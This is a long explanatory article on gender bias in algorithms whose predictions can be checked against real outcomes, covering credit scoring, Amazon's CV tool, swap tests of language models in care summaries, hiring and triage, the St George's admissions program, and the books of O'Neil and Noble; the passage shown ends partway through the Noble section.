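# Gender bias in algorithms whose predictions can be checked against real outcomes

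## How a prediction can be wrong for women

Banks, courts and hospitals use algorithms to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will commit another crime, or a patient will die. Often someone can later check the prediction against what happened. Gender bias then has a fairly plain meaning, which is that the predictions are wrong for women in a way that they are not for men. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define algorithmic bias neutrally, as a systematic deviation from some standard, and note that the standard may be statistical, moral or social. For a loan or a death, the obvious standard is the real outcome. A prediction that meets this standard can still be objectionable, for instance because it accurately reflects an unfair world, but that is a separate objection and needs its own argument.

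### How a model learns from past cases

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, built credit models from 79,386 car loans that a European bank had issued between 2003 and 2009, using the method that lenders use in practice. For each loan, the data include what the bank knew at the start (income, marital status, years in the job, the age and price of the car, the size of the down payment) and whether the loan later went bad. Logistic regression, rather than a person, then sets the weight on each input so that the predicted probabilities of default fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. In the fitted models, an older car raises the probability of default, and a long time in the same job lowers it. For a new applicant, the model combines the same inputs with the same weights to produce a probability. Andreeva and Matuszyk left a fifth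 of the loans out of the fitting and used them to test the models.

The procedure counts every past loan equally, and men had taken out nearly three quarters of these. The weights therefore mostly describe men.

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that "prediction" is a slightly misleading word, because the same methods also answer questions about the present, such as whether a social media account is a bot. The algorithm is then measuring a fact that already exists, as a speech recogniser measures what a speaker said. These estimates can be right or wrong, just as forecasts of the future can.

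A decision combines an estimate with a judgment about harms and benefits. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a judge who must detain or release a defendant before trial. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, the judge should detain anyone whose chance of committing a crime is at least 50%. Outcomes can show whether people with a score of 50% offend half the time, but not whether the two-to-one weighting was right.

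### Outcomes, scores and error rates

The *target* is what the designers want to predict or measure, such as default on a loan. The *recorded outcome* is what the data contain about it. Two records of the same target can differ. The European bank counted a loan as bad once the customer had missed two monthly payments in a row. The US Federal Reserve used a different rule in the 2003 credit data that *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, analyses. It looked for people who were at least 90 days late on an account, or who had a new collection account or public record item against them. A borrower who missed two payments and then caught up could therefore count as a defaulter under the bank's rule but not under the Federal Reserve's. *Ground truth* is the fact itself, where there is one. Sometimes the data contain only a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of one that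 is harder to observe, such as arrests in place of crimes. A bad prediction can look good when it is checked against a faulty proxy.

The model gives each person a *risk score*, a number that expresses how likely the target is. A lender then picks a *threshold* and treats everyone above it as high risk, or "flagged". Suppose a lender scores 1,000 women and later learns what became of all of them (the counts are invented):

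| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of women for whom the target really occurs, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The lender flagged 180 of the 900 women who repaid, so the *false positive rate* is 20%. It missed 40 of the 100 who defaulted, so the *false negative rate* is 40%. Of the 240 women it flagged, 60 defaulted, so its *precision* is 25%.

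The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 180 women, the good payers who were flagged. These women are one fifth of all the good payers, which makes the false positive rate 20%, but they are three quarters of the flagged women, which makes precision only 25%. When women and men have different base rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all of these measures between them, which is why people disagree about which measure to use for reoffending scores.

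Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the lender classified correctly, is less useful than it sounds. The lender's accuracy here is 78%, but it would be 90% if the lender flagged nobody.

Two further measures apply to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. *Calibration* means that predicted rates match actual rates, so about 20% of the people with a score of 20% should default. *Classification* stresses that a score can be calibrated for a whole population but not for a group within it. The *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen good payer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

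### An error that no one intended

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 men and 2,000 women. Among them, 15% of the men (1,200) and 10% of the women (200) defaulted. The lender builds a *sex-blind model*, which does not receive a person's sex as an input, and the model has no other useful input either. The best it can do is predict the overall default rate for everyone, which is 1,400 in 10,000, or 14%.

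A predicted default rate of 14% is 4 points too high for the women and 1 point too low for the men. The model predicts 280 defaults among the 2,000 women, where 200 occur, and 1,120 among the 8,000 men, where 1,200 occur. The two errors of 80 cancel, so the overall average is exactly right and a calibration check on all 10,000 borrowers would find nothing wrong.

The error's effect on women depends on how the lender uses the score. If the lender charges each borrower to cover expected losses, it charges both women and men for 14 defaults in every 100 loans, although women default on 10 and men on 15. If it refuses everyone with a score above 12%, it turns away all the women, who would have got the loan if their scores had been correct. It also turns away the men, but it would have done so with correct scores too. With a threshold of 14.5%, everybody gets a loan, so the error doesn't affect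 whether women get one.

The real car loans show the same pattern with smaller numbers. Women made up 27% of the customers. In the data used to fit the models, 1.30% of the women's loans went bad, against 1.82% of the men's and 1.68% overall. Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted one model with sex and one without, then simulated a lender that refuses the riskiest 60% of unmarried customers. The sex-blind model refused 54% of the women and 65% of the men, while the model that included sex refused 45% of the women and 71% of the men. Both models had an AUC of 0.89 on the test loans, so a bank that looked only at overall performance would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

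Women are often the safer borrowers, though Andreeva and Matuszyk say this need not always be so. CGAP's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide from a financial-inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, draws on work with more than a hundred lenders in developing markets and reports very few cases where men paid on time more often than women.

Unlike the invented example, real models have other inputs that carry information about sex. *Classification* describes how many weak clues, such as the sites in a browsing history, can together identify a person's gender quite well. A model with enough of them can be roughly calibrated for women and men without ever receiving sex as an input. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan expect rough calibration by group whenever a model either receives group membership as an input or can infer it from the other inputs. Their example, a model that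 predicts income from US census data, was close to calibrated for both women and men, but it doesn't test the effect of leaving sex out. The 4-point error in the invented example is therefore a worst case for its base rates and mix of borrowers. The car loans fall somewhere between that worst case and rough calibration. Occupation, income and marital status were all linked to gender there, but leaving gender out still changed the refusal rate for unmarried women by nine points. How much of the error remains in a given system has to be measured.

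### In what sense this is gender bias

No one in the example intended to harm women. Lenders often leave sex out of their models to comply with anti-discrimination law, a practice that *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) links to systematic mispricing of risk. The bias arises because the model learned a pattern that fits one group better than the other, and the group it fits poorly bears the consequences of its errors. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this aggregation bias, which occurs when one model is used for groups for whom the same inputs mean different things. If one group dominates the data, the model ends up fitted to that group.

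When Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted separate models to the car loans for men and women, being single rather than married multiplied the odds of default by about 5.4 for men and 2.3 for women. The sex-blind model used one factor of about 4.3 for everyone, so single women received a penalty that mostly reflected the risk of single men. Adding sex as an input did not fix this, because the model still had one weight for "single", which was slightly larger than before.

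Collecting more data of the same kind would not help either. The invented model would still predict 14% with ten times as many borrowers in the same proportions. With equal numbers of women and men, it would predict 12.5%, which is wrong by 2.5 percentage points for each group.

Some people hold that judging an applicant by her sex is wrong in itself, even when it works in her favour. European law leans towards this view. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use sex in assessing risk. The 4 points exist whichever side one takes, because the disagreement is about which remedies are acceptable.

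### Wrong in one direction, or just less reliable

In the errors described so far, women's predicted risk is too high. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the idea that such consistent errors are a form of bias to the researcher T. Anne Cleary. In the 1960s, she called a test biased for a subgroup when a common formula's predictions of its members' performance were "consistently too high or too low". Cleary was studying Black and white students, but the definition works for any group. Whether an overestimate or an underestimate does harm depends on how the prediction is used. A woman whose risk of default is overestimated can be refused a loan, while one whose risk of death is underestimated may miss out on treatment.

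A model can also be less reliable for women, meaning that it makes more mistakes about them in both directions, overrating some and underrating others, and so is worse at separating the women who will default from those who won't. Adding 4 points to every woman's score, by contrast, would make the whole group's scores wrong in one direction but would not change the ranking among women, or therefore their AUC.

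A prediction can track women's outcomes more closely than men's and still be too low for women. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) compared SAT scores and school grades with the first-year college grades of more than 223,000 US students. Both predictors tracked women's college grades slightly more closely than men's. But when a single formula was used for both sexes, women did slightly better than it predicted and men did worse.

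Both problems occur in the car loans. The sex-blind model had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.79 for women on the test loans. Only 55 of the women's test loans went bad, so chance could move the women's figure by roughly 0.07 either way. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Adding each customer's sex to the model changed who was refused, as above, but barely changed its reliability for women, whose AUC stayed at about 0.80. A separate model for women reached only 0.81.

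*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the difference in error between two groups into parts with different causes, which need different repairs. One part, variance, can come from having too few examples of a group, and more examples should shrink it. Another, noise, arises when the inputs don't contain enough information about the group's outcomes. More examples don't reduce noise, so someone has to measure something new. Suresh and Guttag give a made-up example of the easier repair, in which an engineer's smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's and improves when she adds more pictures of women.

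### How the data record sex and gender

All of these comparisons depend on a crude gender column in a data set. The bank recorded gender in its application data, and Andreeva and Matuszyk divide the customers into female and male. The census data in *Classification* use the codes "Male" and "Female". *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) also has two categories. It examines 4,020 people, nearly 900 of them women, scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. What appears to be the same column is called "gender" in the paper's description of the data and "sex" in its results. An error rate "for women" is therefore a rate for people whom a bank, a court or a census listed as female. With only those two values, nobody can work out a separate error rate for transgender or non-binary people.

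To find out whether an algorithm's predictions are wrong for women, an investigator first confirms that an outcome exists and was recorded reliably, then chooses an error measure and looks for outcomes that nobody recorded. The last steps are to trace the cause of any error and correct it.

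## Deciding whether there is an outcome to check against

"Biased against women" means something different when an algorithm helps predict loan defaults than when it helps choose the best job applicant. A lender can wait to see whether a woman defaults on a car loan, but an employer who hires her from 200 applicants can't find out this way whether she was the best, because the other 199 never did the job.

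### Events, measurable facts and judgements

To decide whether an algorithm can be checked against an outcome, an investigator can start with what it is meant to predict and try to name an observation that would show its answers to be wrong. That observation has to be independent of the decision under test, so it cannot come from the algorithm itself or from people making the same decision.

If the outcome will be observed in the future, the target is an *event*, such as default or death in hospital. A single case is little evidence of whether a prediction of an event was accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a predicted 70% risk of reoffending can be accurate even if the person never reoffends, as long as seven in ten people with that score do. Predictions of an event are therefore biased if they are inaccurate for women as a group.

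The target is a *measurable fact* if someone could observe it now. Examples are which words a speaker said and whether the person holding a phone owns it. In such cases "there is a truth about the matter" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and each individual answer is right or wrong.

When nobody can name an outcome to check an algorithm's output against, the output is a *judgement*. Examples are who deserves a job, which of a frail woman's problems belong in a short summary of her case, and who is the most beautiful entrant in a contest. The organisers of Beauty AI left that last judgement to algorithms in 2016. People can still call a judgement biased, but they have to mean that it treats women and men unequally or that it departs from a standard they can defend.

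| Type of target | Example | What "biased against women" can mean | Claim that an outcome could refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Will she default? | Women's predicted risk is too high, too low or less reliable | Women and men with the same score default equally often |
| Measurable fact | What did she say? | More mistakes, or worse ones, about women | The system mishears women no more often than men |
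| Judgement | Does she deserve the job? | Women get different treatment from men in the same position | None about who deserved it |

Even when an algorithm predicts an event, outcomes settle only part of the argument. Repayment records, for example, have no bearing on whether lenders should set prices by sex. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, warn that companies can exploit distinctions between kinds of bias. A company might show that its system is unbiased in one narrow sense and treat the complaint of injustice as answered. Classifying a case as a judgement changes which evidence is relevant, but it is no reason to dismiss the complaint.

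### Amazon's CV tool

One of the best-known cases of gender bias in an algorithm concerns a judgement of job applicants. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs, which the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

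By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to CVs with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon neutralised these terms but had no guarantee that the models would not use other terms in the same way, and it disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

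Dastin doesn't say exactly what the models learned to imitate. It may have been the CVs of people Amazon hired, or of everyone who applied. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes something like the former and argues that a tool that looks for CVs resembling its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. In either case, the data could not show how well the women Amazon turned away would have done the job. If the models learned from hiring decisions, a model that matched its data perfectly would have reproduced ten years of Amazon recruiters' decisions, including any prejudice in them. The same problem arose in the 1980s at St George's, a London medical school whose admissions program imitated its human selectors.

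This is the main difference from the car loans, where a model that fits its data well has learned something about borrowers. A hiring model's fit to past decisions reflects how recruiters choose. Agreement with human decisions is still worth measuring if there is some reason to trust the humans, but it can't show that they were right.

The evidence against Amazon's tool was instead that the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating, and it is hard to see how that word could help an employer judge someone's programming.

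### Swapping gender in care notes

A *swap test* is an experiment in which the researcher changes only the stated gender in an input and checks whether the output changes. It doesn't require an outcome to check against, so it works for judgements.

Care services in Britain and the US have begun to summarise case notes with large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text like those behind chatbots. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, tested whether such summaries differ by gender. Rickman took 617 real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London local authority, and had a language model write a second version of each that changed only the gender, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Notes that would not make sense with the gender reversed, such as those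 that mentioned a mastectomy, were unsuitable. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Summaries by Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, did not differ significantly between women and men, but those by Gemma, a Google model from the same year, did. Gemma's summaries contained 15,065 words about physical health for the men and 14,391 for the women, and 3,623 words about mental health for the men and 3,351 for the women. Eighteen of the 19 uses of the word "disabled" were about men. Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it described her as independent "despite her limitations".

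The summaries can be partly checked against the original notes, which either mention a chest infection or do not. Rickman looked for 54 medical terms in both the summaries and the notes. Across all four models, there were only 18 cases where a summary contained a term that the notes did not. Gemma was therefore mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

A short summary has to omit most of the notes, and choosing what to omit is a judgement. No later fact will show whether "complex" was the right word for this man's medical history. His summary may exaggerate his needs, or hers may understate the same needs. Even so, two people with identical notes got different descriptions, which is a fault in a service that is supposed to respond to need. Rickman argues that such summaries could lead to women receiving less care. This is plausible, because care managers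 work partly from written records, but the experiment did not measure care decisions.

The tools used to measure gender bias can be biased themselves. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a text sounds, and dropped one because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender changed.

### Comparing selection rates

Another check that needs no outcome compares *selection rates*, the shares of women and of men whom a system selects. New York City law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the audit to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

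Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), for example, reports tests of a model the company sells, which gives candidates between zero and five stars for their fit with a job. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited them. Because the model gives scores, the tests compare the share of each group that scores at or above the overall median, which was 62.8% of 10.4 million women and 60.5% of 13.4 million men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an *impact ratio* of 0.96. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact, so the model passed. The figures omit another 75 million records, about three quarters of the total, because the candidates' gender was unknown.

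The impact ratio does not depend on who would have done the job well. A tool that gave out stars by lottery would pass with a ratio close to 1, and so would a tool that was good at judging men and useless at judging women. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, that half of each group would do the job well, and that the tool picks 50 of each (the numbers are invented). Among the men, it picks 45 of the 50 good candidates and 5 of the others. Among the women, it picks 25 good candidates and 25 others, as a lottery would. The impact ratio is exactly 1, but the tool rejects half of the good women and only a tenth of the good men.

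Unequal rates are also hard to interpret on their own. If a larger share of the women who applied were qualified, an accurate tool would select women more often. US employment law allows for this argument. As Edenberg and Wood describe it, the Supreme Court has read the Civil Rights Act as prohibiting hiring criteria that exclude a group and have no demonstrable relation to job performance. The New York calculation measures whether a tool excludes a group, but not whether its criteria relate to job performance. Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias.

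### Language models as recruiters

Unlike selection rates, which compare different people with different CVs, swap tests hold the CV constant. Researchers have run them on dozens of language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers.

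Gao and colleagues adapted a type of field experiment in which economists send employers matching applications under different names. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the US and invented pairs of candidates for them, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each of 13 models judged 48,048 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. Only pairs with two different answers can show a gender difference. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so its yes rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for men.

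No other model in the test significantly favoured men. Ten of the twelve models from 2024 or later favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The other two, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026), showed no gap.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, also found a preference for women across 29 models and 177 occupations. Models that had been through alignment, the stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Human employers in earlier field experiments favoured women by about 4%. Wang and colleagues then compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions and found that alignment had made the advantage for women about five times as large.

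Whether models favour women depends on the decision. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman based on two documents, then swapped the genders and repeated the choice. When the chosen candidate would benefit, such as by getting a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When choosing someone to lay off or evict, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time, close to half. In the favourable cases, they chose the candidate listed first 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender.

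A test that looks only at hiring decisions can miss a pay bias in the opposite direction. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the same 120 CVs under different names or pronouns. Overall, women were about 14% more likely to get the job, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. Yet five of the seven models offered women less money on average, although the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined.

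The wording of the advert may matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored candidates against adverts whose language stressed either "communal" qualities, such as cooperation, or "agentic" ones, such as ambition. Women's average score fell from 7.53 under the communal adverts to 6.72 under the agentic ones, while men's fell from 7.11 to 6.85, a change that was not statistically significant. The paper treats the result as a penalty for women, but it looks milder in comparison with men's scores, because women scored 0.42 above men under the communal adverts and only 0.13 below them under the agentic ones.

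Small differences may also be due to chance, since some models give different answers to the same question. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models built to return a quick choice that other software acts on. Havinga gave them 70 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, visas and transplants, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the final answers. But one model, Jev, changed 1.4% of its answers when Havinga sent every request again. Single changes in Jev's answers may therefore be noise, although noise would not consistently favour women.

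*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used the same approach to find the cue behind a preference for women. It tested five models on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. Telling the models to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

Together, the tests are good evidence that recent language models often treat a woman's application slightly better than an identical one from a man, at least when the task is to pick someone for a job. The tests use invented applications and short prompts, so they are weaker evidence about the finished products that employers buy.

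They also don't show that the models are wrong about men. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about women and men are accurate, and write that the pattern "could be rational inference or harmful bias". A swap test can't decide this, as the invented lender in the previous section shows. Its sex-blind model overestimated women's risk of default by 4 points, but would pass every swap test because sex was not an input. A model that used each borrower's sex to predict the risks correctly would fail the test.

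A swap test measures equal treatment, which many people value for its own sake. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that systematically favours either sex fails a basic requirement of fairness. That is a widely shared moral standard. In a related test by Havinga, all six models were more willing to accept harm to a man than to a woman when the violence served a greater good. Havinga writes that calling this a bias is a normative position and that "the data cannot settle it".

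### Cases that allow both kinds of check

Researchers can run a swap test on some systems and also check their answers against facts. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) had six language models label 8,243 short public statements true or false. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated the statements. The speaker was described in neutral, male and female terms, such as "assembly member", "assemblyman" and "assemblywoman".

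The verdict differed between the male and female versions for 6.5% to 23.6% of the statements, depending on the model. Each difference proves an error, because both versions of a statement have the same truth label. Llama-3.2 3B had the highest rate, 23.6%, so at least half that share, 11.8%, of its answers across the two versions were wrong. Some verdicts might have changed even if the gender had not, because the models' answers were partly random.

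The truth labels also make it possible to compare mistakes about men and women. Three models called statements false more often when the speaker was a man, and two did so slightly more often when the speaker was a woman. But the error rates for male and female speakers never differed by more than 2.8 percentage points. Most of the changed verdicts cancelled out, so a model could be very unstable and still make about as many mistakes about women as about men.

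A test of medical triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, has no real outcome to check against if the patient is invented. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described an invented patient with a constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three language models, 30 times for each combination of age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 97% of the trials for a 25-year-old man and 7% for a 25-year-old woman. The rates were 67% and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65 the difference disappeared.

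The models had mostly diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain without a known cause. That condition is five to nine times as common in women and mainly affects those of childbearing age, so the models were using a real difference in base rates. Wong argues that they used it badly, because the condition can cause permanent loss of sight and the symptoms call for urgent examination whatever the cause. This is a serious medical argument, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the patients were invented and had no outcomes to check the answers against. Wong also did not compare the answers with those of doctors, and accepts that the test cannot show whether the men's rate or the women's was closer to correct.

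Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, started from the records of about 9,300 real visits to a Boston emergency department. Five language models rated each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that American hospitals use, once with the patient as a woman and once as a man. This allowed three separate checks of the same models:

- **Agreement with people.** The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, gave the same level as the hospital's own triage staff in 44% of cases.
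- **Swap test.** The rating changed in between 10% and 44% of the pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it changed in 12%, and the woman came out as the less urgent case about twice as often as the man. Among patients with chest pain, 91 changes went against the woman and 10 against the man.
- **Outcome.** Young and Matthews looked at whether the patient was later admitted, transferred or died. Of the patients whom DeepSeek-V3.1 placed at the second most urgent level, this happened to 58% of the women and 57% of the men. At no level did the two rates differ by more than 1.3 points.

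The model most biased against women in the swap test was also among the best calibrated between women and men. These results are compatible because changes against women outnumbered changes against men by only about 4% of all pairs, probably too few to move the admission rates much. A calibration check on the chest-pain patients alone might have given a worse result.

Hiring is also a mixed case. An employer could test its scores against how well the people it hired did the job, as researchers tested the SAT against college grades. If the women it hired did better than men with the same score, the score was too low for women. But the employer can see performance only for the people it hired, and that performance is often recorded as a manager's rating, which is another judgement.

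### Whether the line is only one of degree

Given these mixed cases, one could object that the three types of target differ only in degree, because people make the records in all of them. On this view, an "outcome" is just a human decision that nobody is questioning. For example, a bank decides how many missed payments count as a default, a doctor decides whom to admit, and PolitiFact's journalists decided which statements were false.

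A record can be used to check a decision if it could have contradicted that decision, even if human judgement influenced the record. A borrower's payments can show that a loan officer was wrong, because she makes or misses them regardless of what the officer thought of her. Ten years of hiring decisions at Amazon could not have shown that Amazon's recruiters were wrong, because the recruiters made those decisions themselves.

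The objection is right that some records are more independent in this sense than others. The Boston doctors never saw the language models' ratings, so their admissions could have contradicted the models. But if the doctors took women's chest pain less seriously than men's, and the models had learned the same bias from medical texts, the ratings and admissions would agree because both were biased. Death is a better check than admission here, because a doctor's opinion of a patient's symptoms has much less influence on whether the hospital records her as dead.

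## What O'Neil, Noble, Broussard and Benjamin argued

Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Noble, Meredith Broussard and Ruha Benjamin have written some of the best-known books on biased algorithms. All four argue that bias is more than inaccuracy. If they are right, an algorithm could pass every check against real outcomes and still be biased, so it matters which of their examples can be tested that way.

None of the four writes only about women. O'Neil is mainly concerned with harm to the poor, and Benjamin's subject is race. Noble's subtitle includes the word "racism", but her main examples are about Black women and girls. Broussard covers gender as one subject among several.

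### O'Neil on models that get no feedback

O'Neil (2016) uses the title of her book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, as a name for models that are opaque, large-scale and harmful. People can't see how such a model calculated their score, and everywhere they apply may use the same model. O'Neil, a mathematician, worked at a hedge fund during the 2008 financial crisis and came to think that mathematics had helped cause it.

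She also argues that many of these models get no feedback on their mistakes. If Amazon recommended lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would fall and the company would correct the fault. Employers often get no such signal. Kroger, a supermarket chain, rejected a young man named Kyle Behm because of a personality test. O'Neil imagines him going on to run a McDonald's franchise. She doubts that anyone at Kroger would go back to the test to find out what went wrong, since the company has no reason to look at how he did later. A basketball team that passes over a future star does have a reason to look, and can improve its model after watching him play for someone else.

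O'Neil's opening case is harder to classify. In 2011 the school district of Washington, D.C., fired 206 teachers who had low scores in its evaluation system. One of them was Sarah Wysocki, whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Half of her score came from an algorithm that estimated how much she had contributed to her pupils' progress. O'Neil points out that the district could not learn whether it had fired the right people, because they were gone and it took their scores as proof that they were bad teachers.

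Nobody can directly observe how much of a child's progress is due to one teacher, but a model's scores can be inconsistent enough to show that it is unreliable. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, scored 6 one year and 96 the next under a similar model. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so at least one of the scores was probably badly wrong.

Unlike those two cases, O'Neil's example of Gild concerns gender. Gild was a start-up that scored programmers partly on what they did online. It had found that many talented programmers visited a certain Japanese comics site, so a visit slightly raised a person's score. O'Neil notes that if the site, like much of the technology world, was mostly male and had a sexual tone, many women would probably stay away. An employer could test whether this biased the scores by comparing them with the later performance of the women and men it hired. O'Neil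 has no such figures, and she considers Gild tame compared with the other systems in her book.

### The admissions program at St George's

The case in O'Neil's book that bears most directly on women comes from St George's, the London medical school. In the 1970s, the school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places, and its staff rejected three quarters of them on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote a program to do this first round of selection because he wanted to save time and make the process more consistent.

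O'Neil describes the computer as learning from humans how to discriminate. The program did copy human decisions, but it did not learn from data as the car loan models did. According to Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 medical journal editorial, *A blot on the profession*, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote the program accordingly, and modified it until its results matched theirs. Anyone who read the program could therefore see its rules about sex and race.

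The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that applicants with non-European names could lose 15 points and that women lost three on average.

In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls how the program came to light. Joe Collier was a lecturer at the school who had worked on discrimination for years. In November 1986, he walked past an open door and saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. High scores counted against applicants, so this one would have got an interview as a white man but not as a non-white woman.

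In this swap test, Collier changed sex and race together, so it could not show how much each mattered. But the gap between the two scores was 18 points, exactly the sum of the figures in IEEE Spectrum, 15 for race and 3 for sex, so sex probably accounted for about a sixth of it. That fits what Evans told Collier, that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body. The commission found that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The published figure does not separate the women from the rest. O'Neil says the selectors had turned women down on the grounds that motherhood would probably interrupt their careers, and that the program did the same.

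In 1979, St George's had both the program and its human selectors assess that year's applicants, and they agreed in 90% to 95% of cases. The school took this as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

Agreement with prejudiced selectors does not show that a program is fair, and the test would have been too weak even if the selectors had been perfectly fair. If the program had wrongly rejected 60 of 2,000 applicants and invited 60 others in their place, it would have disagreed with fair selectors about only 120 applicants, or 6%, so the school would have recorded 94% agreement and been satisfied.

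Who deserves a medical school interview is a judgement, so there was no real outcome to check the program's decisions against. The evidence against the program was that it deducted points from women regardless of their academic record, much as Amazon's CV tool lowered a candidate's rating for the word "women's".

O'Neil's remedy is a digital version of the blind auditions that orchestras began to hold in the 1970s, in which a sheet hid the musician. The share of women in major orchestras has since grown fivefold. At St George's, a blind process would have meant removing gender, race, names and geography from the data, and judging applicants on what was relevant to studying medicine.

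That seems right for a medical school, but the same remedy can hurt women when the algorithm predicts an event. The sex-blind car loan model refused more unmarried women than the model that included sex. O'Neil considers the US law that bars lenders from linking gender to credit scores a good starting point for regulation, and she accepts that making a model fairer will sometimes make it less accurate. With the car loans, however, much of the harm from the lost accuracy fell on women, so someone who wants to protect women from biased lending has to decide whether equal treatment is worth that harm.

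### Noble on search results for Black women and girls

*Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018) examines Google's search results. Noble is an information scholar who had earlier worked in marketing and advertising for twelve years. Around 2010, she searched for "black girls" while looking for something online that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first result was a pornographic site. In an excerpt from the book in Time, she writes that the results page was full of sexual language although she had not typed "porn" or "sex".

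She also cited Google's suggested searches. When a user typed "why are black women so", the suggestions included "angry", "loud", "mean" and "lazy", along with "attractive" and "confident". In 2013 a United Nations campaign printed similar suggestions over the mouths of women of colour. For "women should", these included "stay at home" and "be slaves".

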